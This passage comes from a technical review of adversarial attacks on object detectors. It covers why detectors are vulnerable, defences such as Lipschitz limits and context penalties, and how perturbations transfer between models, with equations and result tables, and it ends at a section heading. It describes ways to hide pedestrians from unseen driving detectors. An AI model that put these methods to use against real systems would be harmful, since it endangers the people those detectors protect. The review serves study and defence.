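However, the average weight size, m, may change as the number of values in an image, n, grows, and the linear argument does not explain why m is as large as it is. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the attacker's effect grows only in proportion to √n, and if m shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the effect does not grow. Training also affects how vulnerable a network is. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of digit network on attacked images as well as clean ones, its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the images were the same size.

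Real networks are also not linear. Many are linear only within small regions of the input space, with a different slope in each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more boundaries than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the main assumption of the linear explanation. That is probably too strong, because the slopes on either side of a boundary can be similar, and if most are, the network can respond almost linearly along a path that crosses many boundaries.

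Detectors show some evidence of the same curvature. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared PGD attacks with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found that ε/4 did the most damage. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, all four attacks would end at the same perturbation after the 20 steps they used.

A more direct test is to make a detector less sensitive and see whether it becomes harder to attack. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, did this with SSD by limiting its Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how far a network's output g can move for a given change in its input:

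$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

They rebuilt the backbone and the classification head from layers that, with one exception, cannot amplify a change. They left the box head, the confidence threshold and NMS unchanged. The attack was the vanishing version of TOG with an L2 budget of 3, which is a typical change of about 1.5 levels per value on a 300-pixel image. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

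| Dataset | Detector | Clean mAP (%) | Attacked mAP (%) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 97% |
| PASCAL VOC | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 34% |
| KITTI (driving) | SSD | 79.8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| KITTI (driving) | LipSSD | 76.8 | 64.9 | 15% |

This is good evidence that steep responses make detectors vulnerable, but the experiment wasn't perfectly controlled, because the new layers also came with different activation functions and ruled out starting from pretrained weights. It also covered only convolutional detectors. Lébé and colleagues left out detection transformers because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention is still an open problem.

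### Patterns that predict the answer but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary training produces such sensitive networks because it rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person can see it. If faint patterns are useful, a network will learn to respond strongly to them, and an attacker can then alter them without visibly changing the image.

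They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average value of +0.3 in images with a pedestrian and −0.3 in images without one. The texture is useful, with ρ = 0.3. If the budget lets an attacker shift its value by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.2 in images with a pedestrian and +0.2 in images without one, so a detector relying on the texture would tend to get both cases wrong.

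Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data by training a network on labels that looked wrong. For example, they added a faint perturbation to a photograph of a dog that made an ordinary classifier label it "cat", then stored the image with that label. They built a whole training set this way, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

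| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must come mostly from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

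Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose images kept mainly the features used by a network that had been trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. The linear argument alone cannot explain this, since the images had as many pixel values as the originals.

### Objections, and what is known for detectors

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some adversarial perturbations contain no useful features, citing ones that fool a classifier but from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that perturbations towards a random class can carry a little of that class's visible content, which would explain a small part of the 63.3%. This objection is weaker for the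 43.7%, because there the visible content of the photographs points to the wrong class.

Other critics accept the experiment but dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are not as useful as natural ones, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, networks use real parts of the object but respond to them too strongly.

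All of this work is on classifiers, and nobody seems to have published the relabelling experiment for detectors. In principle, a researcher could perturb street scenes until a detector reported pedestrians in empty places, train a second detector on those scenes with the false boxes as labels, and test it on ordinary scenes.

*LipSSD* provides the closest evidence, in its pictures of perturbations. Mostly shapeless noise could make the ordinary SSD report objects that were not there. Against the less sensitive detector, successful perturbations followed car-like structures on driving images and runway-like structures on aerial ones. We would expect this difference if the ordinary detector relied on patterns that people cannot recognise, but only a few examples show it.

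### The threshold and the shared backbone

A detector's confidence threshold turns a partial loss of confidence into a complete miss. In the linear example, changing every pixel value by one level lowers the logit by about 1.06. A detection with a confidence of 0.95 therefore falls below a threshold of 0.5 after 2.8 levels, and one with a confidence of 0.6 after 0.4 levels. With a threshold of 0.005, hiding the 0.95 detection would take 7.8 levels, almost the full budget of 8.

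The confidence threshold also removes a protection that works for classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network, which is confident only about inputs close to those it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, so a user could tell that something was wrong. If a detector's confidence in a pedestrian fell to 1.2%, the pedestrian would be missing from the output.

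The threshold is only part of the explanation, since it doesn't lower the scores. Lébé and colleagues made SSD much harder to attack without changing the threshold.

A detector computes all its boxes and scores from the same backbone features, so an attacker who alters those features can affect every output at once. Attacks that target only these features, such as FacePoison, are enough to defeat a detector. DAG perturbations computed on a segmentation network also harmed a detector with the same backbone. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) similarly found that different attacks on detectors share underlying mechanisms.

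Li and colleagues compared detectors of several designs and concluded that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts specific to detection. Lébé and colleagues adjusted a setting that acts only on the classification loss, and found that the detector also became more resistant to attacks on the localisation loss. They tentatively suggest that the setting changed the features learned by the backbone. But the localisation attack may also disturb the class scores, and the setting may have protected those. Since mAP requires both a good box and the right class, the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

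### Patches that never touch the object

A box's score depends on pixels outside the box, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) noted. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues measured how much an attacker can achieve by changing only those pixels. They attacked YOLOv2 by placing a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel images, covering less than 6% of the area. For each PASCAL VOC class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch.

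Saha and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each image, and mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 76.04% to 55.42%, a relative drop of 27%. mAP was 76.33% with a plain white patch and 76.20% with random noise, so the drop came from the optimised pattern and not from covering the corner of the image. They also ignored false boxes on the patch, because these would have lowered mAP even if the patch hid no objects.

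This attack lowered the probability of the right class but did not target objectness, so some of the lost objects may still have had a box, but with the wrong label. A second version targeted objectness and reduced mAP to 58.49%. The evaluation kept every box with a confidence above 0.005, so a high threshold cannot explain the drop in mAP.

Saha and colleagues then tried to reduce the detector's dependence on surroundings. In one variant, they replaced the filters in the later layers with filters one pixel wide, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. They trained another with a penalty whenever features outside a box influenced that box's score, and a third on images with unrelated objects pasted in. To compare the detectors, they computed one patch per class for each detector on half of the images and tested it on the other half.

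| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | mAP with patch (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Trained with pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| One-pixel filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0 |

The patch had no effect on the detector with one-pixel filters, which confirms that it works by affecting the object's features from a distance. That detector also lost 17 points of clean accuracy, partly because smaller filters reduce what the network can learn. The result with the penalty is more informative, because the penalty nearly halved the patch's damage with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

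Saha and colleagues say the attack exploits contextual reasoning, such as expecting an aeroplane to appear against the sky. Their results only partly support this. Aeroplanes and trains, which have typical surroundings, were among the most affected classes, but so were cats. An out-of-context patch in the corner also had almost no effect, leaving mAP at 75.93%. The adversarial patch may instead produce strong signals that spread through the network, whatever the scene. Patches can also change pixels by any amount, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a faint perturbation's effect comes from the surroundings.

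Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage ones. They attribute this partly to the smaller receptive field of Faster R-CNN's features, which limits how far a local change can reach. Defenders can also use an object's surroundings. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) detects perturbations by checking whether neighbouring regions and objects make sense together, and the check generally worked better on images with more objects.

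Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) observe in *Out-of-the-box* that it is rarely clear why attacks on detectors succeed. Their newer approach is to search for a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient to produce a detection, then alter only those. This links each successful attack to particular pixels, but it doesn't explain why the network is so sensitive to them.

### Why thousands of overlapping boxes offer little protection

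A detector should in one respect be harder to fool than a classifier. A classifier makes one decision per image, while a detector scores thousands of boxes, and an attacker must suppress every good candidate on an object to hide it. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that attacks become harder as they must disrupt more tasks.

In practice, the extra candidate boxes do not protect an undefended detector. In tests by Li and colleagues, an attack on the classification loss with a budget of 8/255 reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 80.4% to 0.1%. This is probably because candidate boxes on the same object cover many of the same pixels and use the same backbone features, so a change that lowers one box's score tends to lower the others.

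The linear example shows how much this matters. Suppose that T candidates all have a confidence of 0.95, and that the attacker follows the sign of their summed gradients. Let r be the correlation between the gradients of any two candidates. If the gradient values follow a normal distribution, the logit of each candidate falls by 8.5 times

$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{T}}$$

The table shows the confidence that remains for each candidate after the attack.

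| Number of candidates | Unrelated gradients (r = 0) | Weakly related (r = 0.2) | Identical (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.004 |

If the candidates' gradients are unrelated, the attack must split its budget among them, and even ten candidates stay above a threshold of 0.5. Once the correlation between gradients exceeds about 0.12, the same budget can suppress any number of candidates, and at 0.2 it suppresses all 1,000. These figures come from an idealised model, but they are consistent with the finding that LIP could hide faces about as well by targeting only the most confident candidate on each.

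This may also explain why Mao and colleagues' finding does not apply to overlapping boxes. Different tasks can depend on different features, but a hundred candidate boxes on one pedestrian all involve nearly the same task.

An attack can easily hide several objects that are far apart because their scores depend mostly on different pixels. An L∞ budget allows the full change at every pixel, so hiding one object uses up none of the budget for another. Hiding objects is harder when they are close enough to share pixels but different enough to need opposite changes, as in the crowds of small faces, where one face's perturbation disrupted its neighbour's.

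## What makes a perturbation transfer?

An attacker who cannot see the victim model relies on it responding to pixel changes in much the same way as the surrogate. In the original DAG experiments, perturbations lost nearly all their effect when the backbone changed. Papers on later attacks report far larger effects, including one case in which a victim lost more than 99% of its mAP. Each attack is based on the assumption that detectors have something in common, and a short gradient calculation shows how much similarity is needed.

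### The angle between two gradients

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by about

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \delta^\top g$$

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what this implies for an attacker with an L2 budget, which limits the length of δ to ε. The attacker knows only ĝ, so his best step points along it: δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. Substituting this step gives

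$$\Delta\ell_{\text{transfer}} \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert_2} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\,\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂. The transferred step therefore achieves a share cos φ of the white-box effect. If the cosine is 1, the surrogate is as good as the victim. If it is 0, the step does nothing to first order, and if it is negative, the step makes the victim's detection more secure.

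Suppose a white-box step on a pedestrian has the same effect as in the earlier linear example, lowering the logit by 8.5 and the score from 0.95 to 0.004. With a cosine of 0.3, the transferred step lowers the logit by only 2.55, from 2.94 to 0.39. The score is still 0.60, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the pedestrian. A cosine of 0.35 or a budget one-sixth larger would have hidden it. Near the threshold, small differences in alignment or budget can determine whether a perturbation seems to transfer.

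Two detectors whose gradients have a cosine of 0.3 have a great deal in common, even though the angle between those gradients is 73 degrees. For a photograph with 562,500 pixel values, two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine of about 1/√562,500, or 0.0013.

For an L∞ budget, the attacker moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of ĝ. The share of the white-box effect that carries over is the fraction of the victim's total absolute gradient at pixel values where ĝ and the victim's gradient have the same sign, minus the fraction where their signs differ. A share of 0.3 means that the signs agree on 65% of that total.

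### Three factors measured in classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested three factors on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s, and on classifiers that detected Android malware. For the digits, they trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks with two layers of 50 neurons. They trained two versions of each model, one with strong regularisation, which pushes the model towards a simple, smooth function, and one with weak regularisation.

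The size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖ in the formula, limits what any attack can achieve. Within each type of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack. Comparing gradient sizes does not work across types, since the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

As the derivation predicts, when the surrogate's and victim's gradients had a higher cosine similarity, the perturbations for the two models were more alike and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box result. An attacker cannot measure this similarity in practice because that requires the victim's gradient.

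The last factor is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find a peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate. The loss of strongly regularised surrogates varied less, and attacks built on them transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only 20% of the training data.

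These models are tiny compared with a detector, and none has a pretrained backbone. The paper is good evidence for the direction of the three effects but gives little evidence of their size in detectors.

### Why a stronger attack can transfer less

The derivation covers one small step. Over many steps, the attacker follows the surrogate's loss into regions where the victim's loss may be quite different. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, for example, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 classifier as the surrogate. The table shows how often each attack fooled the surrogate and two victim models.

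| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Ten steps doubled the success rate on the surrogate and lowered it on both victims. The perturbation had overfitted, much as a model can overfit its training data. Momentum counteracts this by keeping a running sum of the gradients from earlier steps, so that directions that keep recurring outweigh those that appear only once:

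$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t)\rVert_1}$$

The attacker then steps along the sign of m, and μ determines how much of the earlier sum survives.

A perturbation also seems to transfer better when it sits on a broad peak of the surrogate's loss instead of a narrow one. If the victim's loss has a similar broad peak in a slightly different place, the perturbation still produces a high loss on the victim. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that modified surrogate classifiers had a flatter loss around the perturbed images and produced perturbations that transferred better.

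Demontis and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that attacks transfer better when they use their whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate confidently wrong than when they stop as soon as it is wrong. DAG stops early in this sense, because it ignores proposals that are already misclassified.

Wang and colleagues also warn that some published methods fail to beat established baselines under the same settings. This is a greater concern for detectors, because most attacks designed for them combine several of these techniques.

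### What a shared backbone contributes

Many detectors use the same few backbones, and all of a detector's outputs depend on its backbone's features. The best published test of how this affects transfer is in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents the OSFD attack. The test used 2,000 PASCAL VOC images, eight detectors trained on COCO, and a perturbation budget of only 5/255. The table shows results for perturbations computed on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. TOG is the untargeted version, strengthened with momentum and random resizing. All mAP values are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

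| Victim | Backbone | Clean mAP (%) | After TOG | After OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 52.1 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 40.5 | 11.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 65.6 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

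The TOG column is more informative because TOG attacks the detector's output and was not designed to exploit the backbone. Its relative drop was 78% to 93% on victims with the surrogate's own backbone, 73% on the deeper ResNet, and 43% to 46% on the other three. DETR had the largest drop, although VFNet has no counterpart to its attention layers and fixed set of prediction slots. Using a transformer to process ResNet features therefore did not prevent transfer, whereas Mask R-CNN, an older design, was much less affected when its backbone was a transformer.

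*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) comes to the same conclusion about the backbone. In one test with two ResNet-50 detectors, a perturbation computed on Mask R-CNN cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8, a relative drop of 71%. A white-box attack on Faster R-CNN cut its mAP to 0.18.

Detectors with the same backbone may share more than an architecture, however. Developers usually start from weights trained on a large classification dataset, so the ResNet-50 detectors in the table probably began with very similar or identical weights, and all eight then learned from the same COCO images. None of these studies retrained a ResNet-50 from random weights to test whether a shared architecture alone is enough for transfer. That test would matter to anyone attacking a privately trained system.

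### Distorting the features of objects

OSFD is designed around the backbone. Where UEA's feature loss pushed the features of objects towards random values, Ding and colleagues push them away from an amplified copy of the clean ones. The attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j}\left(F_{ij}(T(x+\delta)) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

where Fᵢⱼ is value j of the features at stage i of the backbone, Nᵢ is the number of values at that stage, and k is 3. T is a random transformation of the perturbed image, drawn afresh in each of 200 steps.

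The effect depends on where a feature lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean feature map has a value of 10 in the middle of a pedestrian, 4 at the edge and 0.5 on the pavement. In the middle, the attack compares the current value of 10 with 3 × 10 = 30. It increases the squared difference by moving away from 30, so it lowers the feature. If T rotates the image slightly, the edge feature of 4 may land where the clean map has pavement. The attack then compares 4 with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so moving away means raising the feature. The attack therefore weakens the object and strengthens its surroundings, which blurs the boundary that later layers need to place a box.

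T rotates the image by up to seven degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the whole image, enlarges it by up to 10% depending on the object's size, and then applies a Gaussian blur. All three operations rely on what Ding and colleagues call limited equivariance, meaning that if the image rotates a little, its features rotate with it.

OSFD transferred better than every method it was compared with, from each of four surrogates. The results below are for the Faster R-CNN surrogate and give the average mAP of the seven other detectors, which was 62.2% on clean images.

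| Attack | Transformation | Mean victim mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG | Random resizing | 13.0 |
| Feature loss with k = 1 (NRDM) | Random resizing | 14.7 |
| Feature loss with k = 3 | None | 19.5 |
| Feature loss with k = 3 | Random resizing | 5.8 |
| Feature loss with k = 3 | Enlargement and blur, no rotation | 6.2 |
| Feature loss with k = 3 | All three (full OSFD) | 3.9 |

Amplifying the clean features helps. With the same random resizing, raising k from 1 to 3 cut the remaining mAP from 14.7% to 5.8%. The resizing matters even more. Without it, the feature loss did worse than TOG did with it.

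Ding and colleagues explain this with the mechanism above, since edge features in an untransformed image never line up with empty parts of the clean map. A simpler explanation is that any random transformation keeps a perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. They could have distinguished between these explanations by also applying the same rotation, enlargement and blur to TOG, but they used them only with OSFD.

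Some of the drop in mAP comes from false boxes, as with other untargeted attacks. In the example images, the original objects go undetected, but the surrogate outputs many small boxes around them.

### Random transformations in 2026

The second explanation is the starting point for Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AugTrans*. They argue that attacks fail to transfer because they overfit the surrogate's architecture and features, and they try to prevent it by changing only the input. The attacker draws a transformation t at random from a set 𝒯 and optimises the average result, a technique called expectation over transformation:

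$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(t(x+\delta))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

AugTrans rotates the image around objects by an amount that changes during the attack, resizes it taking several boxes into account, and adds mixed noise. A pattern that works only when every pixel lines up with the surrogate's filters loses its effect under a small rotation, so the optimisation favours patterns that still work when the image is rotated.

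On COCO, the attack lowered the mAP of YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector, from 32.6% to 2.06%. Pandey and colleagues first placed the rotations and enlargements using human-labelled boxes, which a real attacker would not have. Boxes predicted by a detector worked just as well, lowering the mAP to 1.93%.

The attack also reduced DETR to 2.8% and DINO to 5.4%, both with ResNet-50 backbones. The white-box attack AFOG reduced DETR to 4.1% with a budget of 8/255. A transferred perturbation should not normally beat a white-box one, so the two experiments probably differ in more than the attacker's access, for instance in the budget. The transfer results on DETR and DINO do not show that the attack works on detectors with transformer backbones, because both used ResNet-50, the backbone to which OSFD's perturbations also transferred best. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed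 for transformers do better when the attacker knows the target is a transformer.

### Attacking what detectors look at

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, looked for the common property in relevance maps instead of features. A relevance map shows how much each pixel contributed to a given output. To compute one, the method starts with the scores of the chosen boxes and passes them back through the network layer by layer. Each node's relevance goes to the nodes that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

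$$R_n = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^+_{n'm}}\,R_m$$

Here aₙ is the activation of node n and w⁺ₙₘ is the positive part of its weight to node m in the next layer. If two nodes contribute 3 and 1 to a node with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

Three detectors with different architectures produced maps that all highlighted the same stop sign. Chen and colleagues reason that such maps depend more on the picture than on the network, so an attack that disrupts the surrogate's map should also disrupt the victim's. Their attack, RAD, computes a joint map for the 20 most confident outputs and uses gradient steps to suppress it. They used YOLOv3 as the surrogate and perturbed the 5,000 COCO validation images in ten steps, within a budget of 16/255, three times OSFD's.

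| Victim | Clean mAP (%) | Noise control | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight victim detectors, not all eight as the abstract claims. Hybrid Task Cascade's mAP fell by slightly less than half, and EfficientDet's fell by only 35%.

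The noise control, which resizes images for the surrogate and adds strong Gaussian noise, reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 22%. The noise was larger than the changes RAD typically makes, so the control probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary image damage. Still, some of the drop under every attack in the table must come from that damage.

DAG barely transferred in its original form. Chen and colleagues replaced its update rule because the original one made very small perturbations, and the modified attack caused a relative drop of 43% on Faster R-CNN. Much of DAG's poor reputation for transfer may therefore come from how little of the available perturbation budget it used.

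RAD beat DAG by 6.4 points, but its relevance maps may not account for all of that margin. RAD also borrows a technique from classifier attacks, which averages the gradient over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 2, 4 and so on. Without this averaging, the victim detectors scored 3.9 points higher on average under RAD. Chen and colleagues write that they gave DAG the same update rule as RAD, and the formula they cite includes the averaging. If DAG did use it, the relevance maps account for all 6.4 points; otherwise, they account for only about 2.5.

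Transfer also depends on which output the attack targets. When RAD suppressed the relevance maps of class scores, without the averaging, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 20.5%. When it targeted the outputs that determine box size, mAP was 32.5%, slightly higher than under the noise control. Chen and colleagues suggest that class scores transfer better because detectors generally start from a pretrained classifier, an explanation that again involves the backbone.

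Their results with other surrogates fit that idea badly. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN shared a ResNeXt-101 backbone in this study, yet a perturbation computed on Mask R-CNN left Faster R-CNN at 26.5% mAP, while one computed on YOLOv3, which has an unrelated backbone, left it at 17.0%. On Cascade Mask R-CNN, which draws both boxes and outlines, the Mask R-CNN perturbation did more damage than the YOLOv3 one to the outlines (11.1% mAP against 18.6%) but less to the boxes (33.1% against 22.3%). This difference is odd because the detector draws its outlines inside its boxes. The two sets of results may come from different settings, and neither is a firm basis for choosing a surrogate.

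### Objects that tend to appear together

Detectors trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns about scenes, for example that cars often appear with people and rarely with toasters. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) uses these patterns, along with the usual positions and sizes of objects, to make black-box detectors mislabel objects. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) applies the idea to a detector that checks whether the objects it detects belong together.

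The attacker starts with a co-occurrence matrix G, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the number of times that labels i and j appear together in the training data. Suppose the count is 400 for "car" and "bicycle", 50 for "car" and "boat", and zero for "car" and "toaster". An attack that changes the label of a bicycle beside a car to "toaster" would create a pair that never appears in the training data, and the check would reject it. The attacker can choose "boat" instead, or change the car's label as well so that the full set of labels stays plausible. The attacker plans these changes from the surrogate's detections, without querying the victim.

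The first of these attacks uses context, but as Winter and colleagues note, it also uses several surrogates, which help transfer on their own. Its overall success rate therefore does not measure how much the context adds.

An attacker who wants objects to vanish has less need for such a plan. If every pair of labels in a list is plausible, the remaining pairs are still plausible after one label is removed, so a check based on co-occurrence would flag a toaster in the street but not a missing pedestrian.

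### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doubts that one surrogate resembles the victim can use several. He computes one perturbation that lowers a joint loss over M surrogates with parameters θ₁ to θ_M, in the form that Nguyen and colleagues give:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\,\mathcal{L}_m(x+\delta,\ \theta_m), \qquad \alpha_m > 0,\quad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m = 1$$

The weights α matter because detectors compute their losses in different ways, so one may have gradients ten times as long as another's. Suppose two surrogates have gradients of length 10 and 1 at right angles to each other. With equal weights, the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.995 with the long one and 0.10 with the short one, so the second surrogate contributes almost nothing. If both gradients are first scaled to the same length, the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Cai, Tan and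 Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found that normalising the weights in a similar way was critical to the success of their attack, EBAD.

Gradient alignment also explains why several surrogates should help. Suppose that each surrogate's gradient has a cosine c with the victim's and a cosine r with every other surrogate's, and that all have the same length. Their sum then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

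$$\cos\varphi_M = \frac{c}{\sqrt{r + \dfrac{1-r}{M}}}$$

The components of the surrogates' gradients that align with the victim's gradient add up, while the components specific to each surrogate partly cancel. The table uses c = 0.3.

| Number of surrogates | Varied surrogates (r = 0.3) | Similar surrogates (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

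In the earlier pedestrian example, hiding the detection required a cosine of 0.35. Two varied surrogates would reach that value, but ten similar ones would not. The formula assumes a single step and equal cosines. Real detectors will not have equal cosines, but the formula fits the earlier DAG result, in which the summed perturbations from two backbones harmed R-FCN more than either perturbation alone.

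### When the attacker may ask the victim

EBAD also adjusts the weights to suit a particular victim. The attacker computes a perturbation with one set of weights, submits the image to the victim, and uses the response to choose better weights. If the victim resembles the second surrogate, its weight, α₂, should rise over the rounds. This search is much smaller than a search over the pixels, which involves hundreds of thousands of values. With four surrogates, only three weights can vary freely, because the weights must add up to 1. Cai and colleagues report that tuning the weights improves the attack beyond what normalisation achieves.

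This is no longer pure transfer, since the final perturbation depends on the victim's responses. Winter and colleagues class EBAD as a grey-box attack that relies on queries. Someone who uploads a photograph once, to a site whose detector he never sees, can use OSFD or a joint loss with fixed weights, but he has no responses to tune with. An owner who monitors incoming images may also notice a series of near-identical ones. EBAD's tuned results are therefore not directly comparable with OSFD's, and ranking them together favours EBAD. Cai and colleagues also produced single perturbations that fooled several black-box detection and segmentation models at once, which is closer to what the uploader needs. However, EBAD aims to make detectors mislabel objects, not to hide them.

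A purely query-based attack does not need the victim to resemble another model, because it has no surrogate to compute gradients on. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), or PRFA, uses only the boxes that the victim returns and the top class score for each. It runs several random searches in parallel, each of which flips the sign of the perturbation inside a rectangle and checks whether the victim's detections get worse. To keep this manageable, it limits the search using prior knowledge of where white-box perturbations tend to concentrate.

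Chen and colleagues mention an earlier query-based attack on detectors that worked well but needed more than 30,000 queries, which a model's owner could easily notice. PRFA's search is meant to be faster, and they report that the finished images also transfer to other detectors. PRFA's rectangles may help the images transfer, because a coarse pattern has less fine detail that could fit only one detector, but this explanation is untested.

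## How far do perturbations transfer in independent tests?

Most of the transfer results above come from the papers that introduced the attacks, so the attacks' developers chose the surrogates, victims and budgets. Two groups have since run published attacks on a common set of detectors. In the April 2025 version of their survey, Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD, which combines several surrogates. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues compared EBAD with three other attacks. The two studies seem to disagree. In the first, EBAD seldom reduced an unseen detector's mAP by more than a quarter. In the second, OSFD, one of the other three attacks, reduced the mAP of five unseen detectors by more than 84%.

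### Forty-nine pairs of surrogate and victim

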